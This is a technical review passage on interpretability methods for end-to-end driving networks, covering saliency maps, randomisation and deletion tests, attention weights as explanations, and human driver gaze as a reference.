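A fault that NVIDIA's team found in 2019 shows what a map of important pixels can miss. Scores in their simulator kept rising, but the cars were driving less steadily on real roads. Bojarski and colleagues explain that the simulator warped recorded frames as if the world were flat, which distorted utility poles and anything else standing up from the road. The shifted pictures in the training data had the same distortions, and the networks had learned to use them as a shortcut. A network could track the human driver's route by following a path that minimised the distortions, without relying on the road.

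Networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in simulation. The test set accidentally included some recordings of human lane changes, and the networks were following them.

The team then designed a test for this fault. A human drove the same road twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and the network drove in simulations built from each recording. A network without the fault should return to the centre both times, whereas one that uses the distortions drifts towards the human's side. The score is 0% if there is no such drift and 100% if the network matches the human's offset. Networks trained to copy human paths often scored above 50%. When the team trained networks to follow the labelled lane centre instead, scores fell below 5% and the cars drove well on real roads.

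The NVIDIA paper recommends its saliency display for finding hidden bugs, but attributes the discovery of this one to the strange lane changes. The display probably wouldn't have helped much, because it shows which pixels the network responds to but not which property of them it uses. A lane edge is highlighted whether the network relies on its position or on how the warping has altered it. The team found that networks could exploit even pixel-level effects too subtle for people to see.

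### Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and occlusion

Other methods do take the output into account. Write S(x) for the steering value that the network produces from image x. A gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Gradient saliency measures how much the steering would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the whole network, including the fully connected layers, computes it. However, it describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a network is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian, making the pedestrian slightly fainter may not change the braking, so the gradient there is close to zero even though removing the pedestrian would release the brake.

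Integrated gradients address this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, to the real one:

E_IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. It gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight αₖ, which is the average gradient of the output over that map's N cells, and then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

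αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  E_CAM = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In the toy network that steers by the first deep map's top-right cell, α₁ = 0.01/4 = 0.0025 and α₂ = 0. Grad-CAM therefore shows only the first deep map, which correctly peaks at the top right. If the cell's weight changes to −0.01, the Grad-CAM map goes blank because Grad-CAM keeps only evidence that increases the output. In a steering network, that is the evidence for turning right, so an engineer who wants the evidence for turning left has to apply Grad-CAM to −S.

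Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each map, it can highlight cells that don't affect the steering. When the steering depends only on the second map's top-left cell, Grad-CAM displays that whole map and marks the top-left and top-right cells equally. Grad-CAM is also coarse. In one of the steering networks that Bojarski and colleagues used to test VisualBackProp, the last convolutional layer is 17 cells wide and one cell high, so Grad-CAM on that layer could separate left from right, but not near from far.

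Occlusion is the simplest method to interpret. Cover a region R with a grey patch, run the network again on the altered image x_R, and measure the change:

O(R) = |S(x) − S(x_R)|

Unlike the other maps, an occlusion map shows how the network's output changes when parts of the image are covered. It needs a separate run for every patch, about 150 for 10-pixel squares on a 209 × 65 image. It can also miss what the network responds to. If the car would brake for either a red light or a pedestrian and both are present, covering just one changes nothing.

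### Randomisation tests

Saliency methods can disagree about the same frame, so researchers needed a way to reject bad ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the model-parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new map with the original at each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal.

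In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The two sets of maps should again differ.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation makes a cleaner gradient map by setting negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. In the model-parameter test, both guided methods produced almost the same picture no matter how much of the network was random.

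Integrated gradients and the related method of multiplying the gradient by the input gave mixed results. Randomising the network's top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the output, but a person could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the map. Multiplying by the input puts its outline into the map, whatever the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps from the failing methods looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. This is a particular problem for driving because lane lines, kerbs and the outlines of cars are all edges, so a map that only traces edges will seem to show that the network uses the right cues.

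Passing these sanity checks is a minimum requirement, one that even the most naive method should meet according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed had done well on other measures. Adebayo and colleagues tested image classifiers, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that locate objects.

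VisualBackProp's result on the model-parameter test follows partly from how the method is built. The test randomises weights starting from the output, and PilotNet's last three layers are fully connected. Randomising them would make the steering meaningless but leave the map unchanged. The map could change only once the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. VisualBackProp's resemblance to LRP is also less reassuring than it seemed in 2016. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applied the same test to LRP on an image classifier, and the outline of a bird remained after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

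### Deletion and insertion scores

Randomisation can rule a method out but can't rank the ones that pass, so researchers often use deletion for that. They cover the pixels that a map scores highest, then progressively more, and record how the output changes. If covering the top-scoring tenth of the picture reverses the network's decision with one map but changes nothing with another, the first map is better by this test. Plotting the similarity between the new and original outputs against the covered area gives a curve. The area under that curve is the deletion score, and a lower score is better.

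Insertion works in the opposite direction, starting with a blank or blurred picture and revealing the highest-scored pixels first. With a good map, the original output should return early, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Both scores rely on images unlike any that a network trained on ordinary roads has seen. If a grey rectangle covers part of the lane, its sharp border might resemble a kerb or the back of a lorry, and the network may steer in response to the rectangle rather than to the loss of what it hides. Early in insertion, the image is blank except for a few fragments of road. A large change in output can therefore mean either that the covered pixels mattered or that the image was unfamiliar.

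Retraining the network on masked images would make them part of its training data, but the score would then apply to a different network. Removing an object and filling the gap with realistic road is more promising.

### Pixel maps against object maps

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) used deletion to compare four kinds of saliency map on driving networks. Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM scored individual pixels. The fourth scored whole objects, such as a vehicle, a lane or a traffic light, by covering each object's bounding box and measuring how the prediction changed.

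The researchers tested three networks on 500 two-frame clips. The networks predicted which of three actions was available (accelerating, steering left or steering right) and didn't plan a path. Since an object map can cover only whole boxes, they compared the methods at equal covered areas, up to 60% of the picture. The deletion scores were as follows, with lower being better.

| Map | LRCN-18 | LRCN-50 | 3D-CNN |
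|---|---|---|---|
| Object occlusion | 30.94 | 40.01 | 33.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.01 | 42.18 | 38.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 47.30 | 38.64 |
| Gradient | 44.27 | 46.37 | 39.37 |

Object maps came first on all three networks, although their lead over integrated gradients was small on two of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that object maps are more faithful, but they also explain why these maps were likely to come first. An object map ranks objects by how much covering them changes the prediction, and the deletion score then covers the top-ranked objects and checks whether the prediction changes. Both the method and the test therefore depend on covering objects, which produces unnatural pictures. The comparison among the three pixel methods doesn't have this circularity. Of those three, integrated gradients did best on two networks and Grad-CAM did narrowly best on the third.

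The study also had five licensed drivers rate how convincing the maps were on a scale of 1 to 5. Object maps averaged between 3.52 and 4.20. Among the pixel maps, plain gradients had the highest average rating on every network, yet they had the worst deletion score on two of the three. The pixel maps' ratings differed by at most 0.25 points on any one network, and five raters is a very small sample, but the results don't suggest that the raters could identify the more faithful pixel map by eye. A map's similarity to a human driver's gaze would be much the same kind of evidence as these ratings.

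In another test, participants saw only the parts of a picture that a map marked as important and judged which actions were available. This is an insertion test with people in place of the network, so it measures whether the highlighted parts make sense to a person. Their answers matched those they gave for the full picture about 75% of the time with object maps and 74% with the best pixel maps.

A saliency map that highlights many objects can look convincing while making the cause of an error easy to miss. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints*, show a heat map that highlights many objects, including a nearby vehicle on the left that any driver would watch. The network's prediction was wrong, and they attribute the error to a distant vehicle on the right, which was also highlighted but easy to overlook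 among the others. A safety driver glancing at this map would probably have felt reassured. Engineers might still be able to use such maps as an alarm, if unusual maps tend to precede failures.

### Testing a map against a planted cause

None of these tests compares a map with a known right answer, because nobody knows what a trained driving network uses. Researchers can get round this by planting a cause and checking whether the map reveals it. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in a study of whether networks rely on the same parts of a real road image and its synthetic copy. To make each map, an optimisation algorithm looks for a small, smooth change to the camera image that moves the network's output by a set amount. The map shows how much each pixel had to change. Comparing these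 maps revealed the planted mechanism, which a comparison of the networks' outputs missed.

Without a planted cause, the results are harder to interpret. Safaei and colleagues tested a steering network and two networks that mark drivable road and lane lines, using synthetic images from ten generators. Similarity between outputs or between images was at best a weak guide to similarity between saliency maps. The networks may have reached similar outputs from different evidence. But the researchers acknowledge that their mapping method is noisy and sensitive to its settings, so some of the disagreement may come from the maps themselves.

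## Attention weights as explanations

The saliency methods used on PilotNet estimate afterwards which pixels mattered. A network with attention already computes a weight for every element it draws on, so displaying these weights takes almost no extra work. Because the weights are part of the calculation, they can suggest what the network used, but a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the driving.

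An attention layer gives element i a new vector yᵢ by adding up vectors from all the elements j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) and sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The network computes a query qᵢ from element i and a key kⱼ from each element j, each a list of d numbers. Their dot product divided by √d is the score sᵢⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The value vector f(xⱼ) is element j's vector xⱼ multiplied by learned matrices.

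Suppose the element that stands for the car's plan draws on three objects, with d = 4 and value vectors of two numbers.

| Object | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |

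The weighted sum is (0.16, 0.98). A display of the weights would highlight the van, which has two-thirds of the weight, but the van's value vector is so short that it contributes only 0.07, while the pedestrian contributes 0.98.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that the separator tokens marking the end of a passage in the language model BERT received large attention weights but contributed little, because their value vectors were short. They recommend measuring the length of the weighted vector, αf(x), instead of the attention weight α alone.

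Even that length doesn't predict the effect of removing an object, because the remaining weights must still add up to 1. Without the van, the pedestrian's weight rises from 0.24 to 0.73, and the second number in the sum rises from 0.98 to 2.92. The van itself adds almost nothing to the sum, but its presence reduces the pedestrian's contribution.

### Kim and Canny's attention filter

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built attention into a steering network and then tested the regions it highlighted. Five convolutional layers, modelled on those of DAVE-2, reduce each camera image to a grid of 10 × 20 cells. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier frames, assigns each cell a weight, multiplies the cell's features by that weight and predicts the inverse turning radius, 1/r. The data came from three sources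 and totalled about 16 hours, or 1.2 million frames, mostly of highway driving in clear daytime weather.

Adding attention barely reduced accuracy. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the attention networks had an average steering error in testing of 2.44 to 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 degrees for the same convolutional layers without attention. The attention networks did slightly better than this baseline on a Hyundai dataset and slightly worse on one from Udacity.

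Kim and Canny didn't expect every highlighted region to matter. The attention weights control what later layers receive, so they have to let through anything that might turn out to be relevant, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand. Their filter removes the false leads:

1. Enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the image and scatter 500 points over it, more densely where the weights are high.
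2. Group nearby points into blobs and draw an outline around each one.
3. Black out the pixels inside one outline and run the network again.
4. Keep the blob if the steering prediction gets worse, and otherwise delete it from the map.

The filter discarded 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai data and 58% on the Hyundai data, so most of the blobs in the raw attention maps had no notable effect when masked individually. The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because Kim and Canny don't say how large an effect had to be for a blob to be kept, and blacking out patches has the usual faults of occlusion tests. The filter also keeps only blobs whose masking makes predictions worse. It would therefore discard a region that was misleading the network, which an engineer would want to find, because masking that region would improve the steering.

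Adding attention doesn't guarantee a readable map either. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding standard attention to ChauffeurNet produced "vague and verbose attention maps".

### Attention over sensors and over objects

TransFuser, the CARLA network with the target-point shortcut, uses attention to fuse camera and lidar features. Cells from both sets of features form one sequence, and each cell can draw information from the others. A large weight may mean only that a camera cell took information from a lidar cell, which doesn't show that a particular object changed the path.

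*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests fusion attention more directly by corrupting one or both sensors. As the researchers corrupted one sensor more heavily, its weights fell steadily and the intact sensor's weights rose. With both sensors about half corrupted, the error reached about 1.3 metres with the attention factors off, but stayed near 0.3 metres with all of them on. This shows that the attention affected the output, but because the experiment corrupted whole sensors, it can't confirm that a highlighted object mattered.

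Attention is easier to interpret in *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) because its elements are objects. The transformer receives a list of nearby vehicles and route segments, each described by six numbers such as position, size and speed. A learned summary token gathers information from the list, and a decoder turns the token's final vector into a trajectory. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Renz and colleagues ranked the vehicles by adding up the summary token's attention weights on each one across all layers and heads.

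PlanT's attention weights can be used to rank the vehicles in a scene by relevance. In a test of this ranking, the rule-based expert that PlanT had learned to imitate drove while seeing only the top-ranked vehicle at each step. It kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it saw only the nearest vehicle. In one scene, PlanT ranked a distant vehicle that it would have hit without braking above two closer ones that were pulling away. In another, most of the attention went to a vehicle close behind, and the ranking missed the relevant one.

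The result shows that PlanT's attention usually picks out a vehicle that a careful driver needs to react to. Because the score doesn't use PlanT's own plan, it doesn't show that PlanT reacted to that vehicle.

Renz and colleagues also conclude that PlanT is more explainable than PlanCNN, a convolutional planner whose ranking let the expert keep only 82.8% of its score. But they ranked PlanCNN's vehicles by removing each one and measuring how far the plan moved, which measures what a planner uses more directly than attention weights do. The ranking may therefore be accurate, and PlanCNN may have reacted to the wrong vehicles.

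### How layers mix objects together

After the first layer of a transformer, an object's slot also holds information about other objects. By the second layer, a slot labelled "van" may carry a good deal of information about a pedestrian, so a large attention weight on that slot is hard to interpret.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well attention weights match each word's influence on the prediction in a six-layer language network that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, but only 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third.

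Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the original inputs. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix W. It then mixes in the identity matrix I, because each layer also passes its input on unchanged, and multiplies the matrices of all L layers together:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I, and rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Suppose that in layer 1 the van's slot puts 0.9 of its weight on the pedestrian's slot and 0.1 on itself, while every other slot attends only to itself. In layer 2, the plan's slot puts 0.8 on the van's slot and 0.2 on the pedestrian's, so the raw layer-2 weights rank the van first. Rollout averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix. The van's slot then holds 0.55 van and 0.45 pedestrian, and the plan's slot draws 0.4 from the van's slot and 0.1 from the pedestrian's. Rollout therefore ranks the pedestrian above the van, with 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.28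 against 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22.

In the verb network's last layer, rollout correlated at 0.71 with the effect of blanking out words, compared with 0.29 for the raw attention weights. But in a network that classified sentences by sentiment, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13.

Rollout assumes that information travels in exact proportion to the weights and combines linearly. It ignores the lengths of the value vectors, so it would still favour the parked van in the three-object example, and it ignores the nonlinear steps between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as an approximation of how the network's internal vectors change. In driving VLAs, each token can draw only on earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the sequence, which in Alpamayo-R1 holds the camera images.

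### The dispute over attention as explanation

Natural language processing researchers have argued over whether attention weights explain anything. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied text classifiers in which a recurrent network processed the words and an attention layer then weighted the results. Its argument has two premises.

One of the paper's arguments is that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.37, and the correlation between attention weights and the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. In a simpler network that didn't mix the words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute much of the paper but find this part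 convincing. A driving planner can be tested in the same way by deleting each object and checking whether the plan changes most for the objects with the largest weights.

The other premise is that different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, the alternative weights explain the prediction just as well as the originals. Jain and Wallace held the rest of the network fixed and searched for weights that were as different as possible but kept the output almost unchanged, and they often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the output was the same.

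When a planner stops the car behind a queue at a red light, the light and the vehicle ahead may both have value vectors that lead to braking. An engineer could then move attention weight from one to the other and the car would still brake. By Jain and Wallace's reasoning, the engineer can't then say that the car braked because of whichever object had more weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, but the search replaces those weights separately for each text. Jain and Wallace therefore did not show that any single network would produce all the alternative weights. Likewise, the engineer's planner might never shift its attention weight to the car ahead in such a scene. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a yes-or-no output is especially easy to preserve, so the same search may succeed less often when the output is a trajectory.

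They also reject the demand for a unique explanation. The red light and the queue may both be good reasons to stop, so finding one doesn't make the other false. That might satisfy a passenger, but an investigator who needs to know whether the car would have stopped without the queue can't find out from the weights.

For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to match the original predictions while using different weights. They succeeded, although the weights differed less from the originals than those in Jain and Wallace's search. They then imposed each set of weights on a simpler network that processed every word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently carried information about which words matter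 for the task, but the scores don't show how much the original network's predictions depended on those words.

Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls would transfer easily to driving. The first is to retrain the network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so they excluded those datasets from the debate. If a planner drives just as well with equal weights, there is little point in interpreting its attention.

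The second control is to retrain the network with different random seeds and measure how much the attention weights vary from the seed alone. They could vary a lot, since a training penalty in Kim and Canny's networks made the attention maps visibly broader but barely changed the steering error. Even if the weights do vary, each map might still be a fair description of its own network.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and reached the more moderate conclusion that attention is only a noisy guide to importance.

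### Checking a planner's attention by removing objects

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran the deletion test on a driving planner. They used PlanT 2.0, which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, had designed so that researchers could easily add, move or remove objects. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured the change in planned speed, Δv, and the ADE between the old and new paths. An object's relevance was

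R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

and an object counted as relevant if R was greater than 1. The thresholds are this high because merely reordering the list of objects can change PlanT 2.0's plan, and 99% of those changes fall below them.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then ranked the objects by attention and flagged every object above the first sharp drop in the scores. Weights from the last layer alone did worst. Rollout gave fewer false alarms than summing the weights over all layers and heads, but it missed more relevant objects. The results for the summed weights follow, where recall is the share of relevant objects that the method flagged and precision is the share of flagged objects that were relevant.

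| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

These figures overstate the method's performance, because recall and precision come from different settings for the size of the drop, each chosen to give the best result. The high thresholds may partly explain the low precision, since an object whose removal changed the planned speed by 1.5 m/s would count as irrelevant. But they don't explain the low recall when two objects were relevant, because every missed object had a large effect on the plan.

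The attention tended to single out the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this comes from training, because PlanT 2.0 imitates an expert that sets its speed largely by that vehicle. In one scene, the method flagged a car ahead that was already leaving the intersection and missed the one crossing the planner's path. The same tendency would have scored well on the original PlanT test whenever the vehicle ahead was the one to avoid.

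*VLG-Drive* (2026) examines attention in a planner that works from camera features. It reports that cells along the intended path made up 2.19% of the planner's main feature grid but received 12.89% of the attention, about six times their share. The researchers replaced selected features with the average feature from the same camera and recomputed the trajectories. They conclude that the plans depend on a small set of cells concentrated along the path. This test gives better evidence than the attention map alone, but about 87% of the attention fell elsewhere. In driving VLAs, researchers can also block attention between the rationale and the trajectory, which tests a whole route through the network.

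When a planner takes a list of objects as input, engineers can remove an object and rerun the planner so quickly that they rarely need attention as a substitute. The original PlanT processes a scene in about 11 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, so removing 20 vehicles one at a time would take roughly a fifth of a second. That delay might matter in a moving car, but not to an engineer studying a recorded drive.

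## Human driver gaze as a reference

Saliency maps and attention weights suggest where a driving network gets its information, but there is no ground truth to check them against. Human gaze might serve as a reference, since an eye tracker can record where a driver looks at each moment. If a network's map highlights the same places, the network may be driving for the same reasons, but the match would not prove it.

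### Recording gaze in the car and in the laboratory

Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, describe DR(eye)VE, a dataset of driver gaze recorded on real roads. Eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses for a total of 74 five-minute drives. Software matches the video from the glasses to video from a camera on the car's roof and transfers the gaze points to the roof video. To make a gaze map for one frame, the researchers take the gaze points from the surrounding second, place a small Gaussian on each and keep the highest value at every pixel. They then scale the map to sum to 1, making it a probability distribution over where the driver looked.

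Each of these maps comes from a single driver, since two people can't drive through the same moment. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, avoided this limit by recording gaze in a laboratory. Their dataset, BDD-A, has 1,232 dashcam clips of about ten seconds each (3.5 hours), all chosen because the car brakes in a busy area. The researchers showed the clips to 45 people with driving experience, who imagined that they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student. At least four people watched each clip, and the gaze map combines their eye movements.

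Xia and colleagues average several observers because an eye tracker records only one location at a time. When a cyclist and a traffic light are both important, people look at them in different orders, so a combined map is more likely to mark both. Averaging also gives less weight to glances at trees and buildings.

To compare in-car gaze with laboratory gaze, they collected laboratory gaze for 200 DR(eye)VE clips. The in-car maps highlighted fewer cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and in 71% of trials online participants judged the laboratory map closer to where a good driver would look. However, laboratory viewers also miss things a driver would check. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (2024) reports that many people who watched DR(eye)VE videos on a monitor didn't check the intersecting road when the car had to give way, because little of it was visible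 on the screen.

### Scoring one map against another

Let Y be the gaze map and P the network's map, each summing to 1 over N cells. Researchers mostly use three measures of agreement:

- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is Σᵢ Yᵢ ln(Yᵢ / Pᵢ). It is zero for identical maps and becomes very large if P is close to zero somewhere people looked.
- The correlation coefficient (CC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the cells of Y and P. It is 1 if the two maps rise and fall together exactly.
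- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the individual gaze points. Subtract P's mean from every cell, divide by P's standard deviation, and average the results at the points where people looked. A positive score means that P was above its own average there.

Suppose an image has four cells: near pavement, road ahead, opposite lane and far pavement. In four frames out of five, the gaze map is (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). In the fifth, a pedestrian steps off the far pavement and the gaze map becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6). The average over the five frames is (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2). Now take a "network" that ignores the image and outputs this average every time. In an ordinary frame, its KL divergence is

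0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.2) = 0.04

because the other two terms are zero. For NSS, say there is one gaze point per frame, on the road ahead in ordinary frames and on the far pavement in the fifth. The constant map has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.206, so an ordinary frame scores (0.6 − 0.25) / 0.206 = 1.70.

| Frame | KL (lower is better) | CC | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.04 | 0.98 | 1.70 |
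| Pedestrian steps out | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Average of all five | 0.12 | 0.80 | 1.31 |

An average correlation of 0.80 looks impressive for a map that contains no information about the current image and misses the only pedestrian.

Real gaze data has the same weakness, because drivers look towards the road's vanishing point most of the time. On DR(eye)VE, the average map from the training data had a correlation of 0.51 with the recorded gaze, while the network that Palazzi and colleagues trained to predict gaze reached only 0.56. In frames where the driver looked away from the usual spot for a reason connected with driving, such as turning or overtaking, the average map scored 0.22 and the network 0.41.

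The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. When Xia and colleagues tested the DR(eye)VE network on BDD-A without retraining it, a constant map beat it on KL divergence (1.50 against 1.95) but lost on correlation (0.46 against 0.50). Their own gaze predictor beat both, with a KL divergence of 1.24 and a correlation of 0.59.

Gaze predictors have improved since then. *FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.64 in normal driving, 0.67 in safety-critical scenes and 0.52 in accident scenes, on a benchmark that combines four gaze datasets. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but gaze is still hardest to predict in accident scenes, where a reference would be most useful.

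### Does agreement with gaze go with better driving?

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, compared a driving policy's attention with human gaze and also measured how well the policy drove. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove for a total of ten hours in the CARLA simulator, and the researchers trained a network to predict their gaze. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that controls only the throttle and brake. During the first 500 training steps, a penalty based on KL divergence pulled the policy's attention weights towards the predicted gaze. The policy's input was the simulator's own label for every pixel (road, car, pedestrian and so on), which is much cleaner than a camera image.

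The comparison included the same policy without the gaze penalty and another that began with behaviour cloning. Each result is an average over five training runs. Success means completing the task in an unfamiliar town without a collision.

| Policy | CC with gaze, car following | Success, car following | CC with gaze, left turn | Success, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with gaze penalty | 0.43 | 62% | 0.25 | 65% |
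| Behaviour cloning, then reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 46% | 0.21 | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.24 | 18% | 0.18 | 33% |

The gaze-guided policy did best in both tasks by a wide margin, although its success varied greatly between runs. Among the other policies, agreement with gaze was a poor predictor of success. In left turns, the policy that started with cloning agreed with gaze slightly more than the one trained by reinforcement learning alone, but succeeded less often. Across all 15 training runs, agreement accounted for 38% of the variation in reward in left turns and 13% in car following, where the relationship was not statistically significant. Even these figures may overstate the relationship, because the gaze penalty raises agreement by design and would produce a correlation if it improved driving for any reason.

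Another experiment by Zhuang and colleagues suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on human gaze. In four scenarios with hidden pedestrians or vehicles, they replaced the predicted gaze with class activation maps, a type of saliency map related to Grad-CAM. Average success was 75% with gaze, 72% with activation maps, 56% with no guidance and 51% with random masks. In one scenario, the activation-map policy was much further from gaze than the gaze-guided policy (a KL divergence of 4.92 against 3.67) but succeeded almost as often (77% of trials against 79%). Guiding the policy towards relevant objects probably helped, whether or not people would have looked at them.

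The reference in this study is also only a prediction of gaze. It had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded gaze and an NSS of 0.54, barely above the 0.52 of a fixed blob in the centre of the image.

### Using gaze to choose what a network sees in detail

Human vision is sharp only in the fovea, a small region at the centre of gaze. *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention* (Xia, Kim and colleagues, 2019) applies the same arrangement to a driving network. The network receives the whole frame at a low resolution of 72 × 128 pixels, plus two square patches cropped from the full-resolution image. A gaze predictor trained on BDD-A chooses the patches, and the network predicts the car's speed one second ahead.

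| Choice of detailed patches | Mean speed error |
|---|---|
| No patches | 9.6 km/h |
| Random | 11.2 km/h |
| Always the centre | 9.4 km/h |
| Two highest points of predicted gaze | 9.1 km/h |
| Random draws weighted by predicted gaze | 8.5 km/h |

Taking the two highest gaze points reduced the error by only 0.3 km/h compared with always looking at the centre. The weighted draws did better, perhaps partly because they covered more of the scene. Their patches overlapped by 32% from one frame to the next, compared with 92% for the two highest points. A fairer control would have drawn patches at random from a constant, centre-weighted map.

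At speeds below 36 km/h, gaze-guided patches helped significantly more when the driver was reacting to pedestrians. This result is more interesting than the average, because a constant central view is least adequate in these situations. However, the test was open-loop, so it shows that detail from these patches helped predict a human driver's speed, not that the network would have driven more safely. *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* (2019) also reports lower prediction error for an agent trained on both raw images and images masked by predicted gaze.

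FocusDrive, a driving VLA, applies a related idea to its rationale. Before planning, it names an object and points to an image patch that contains it. It learned to do this from points that a human annotator marked in 13.1% of the training scenes, not from recorded gaze. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans in recorded scenes, it scored 88.9 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and progress, compared with 87.6 for a version with a text-only rationale. After reinforcement learning, the gain was 0.9 points. The text-only version wasn't trained on the marked points, so the gain could come partly from the extra labels.

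### From looking in the same place to deciding for the same reason

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) states that weighting a driving network's features by predicted gaze prevents causal confusion, citing the BDD-A study. But that study trained only a gaze predictor, not a driving policy. The periphery-fovea study trained a driving network and measured its speed errors, but did not test whether the network relied on shortcuts.

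The claim is plausible for some shortcuts. Drivers rarely stare at a lamp on the dashboard, so training on gaze should discourage a network from relying on one. It does not protect against shortcuts outside the image. A network with the inertia problem could highlight the red light the driver is watching, and so match the driver's gaze almost perfectly, but keep the car still only because its speed reading is zero.

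A system can match human gaze without making any driving decision, as the BDD-A predictor does. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that general-purpose models with no training on gaze data prioritise much the same parts of an image as people searching it. Agreement therefore shows that a network has picked out places people find relevant, but not how it uses them.

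Zhuang and colleagues conclude that, during one left turn, the gaze-guided policy responded to the oncoming vehicle while the unguided policy responded to the pavement. Their evidence is the attention maps and the unguided policy's poor results in an unfamiliar town. Removing the vehicle and then changing the pavement would have tested the claim directly.

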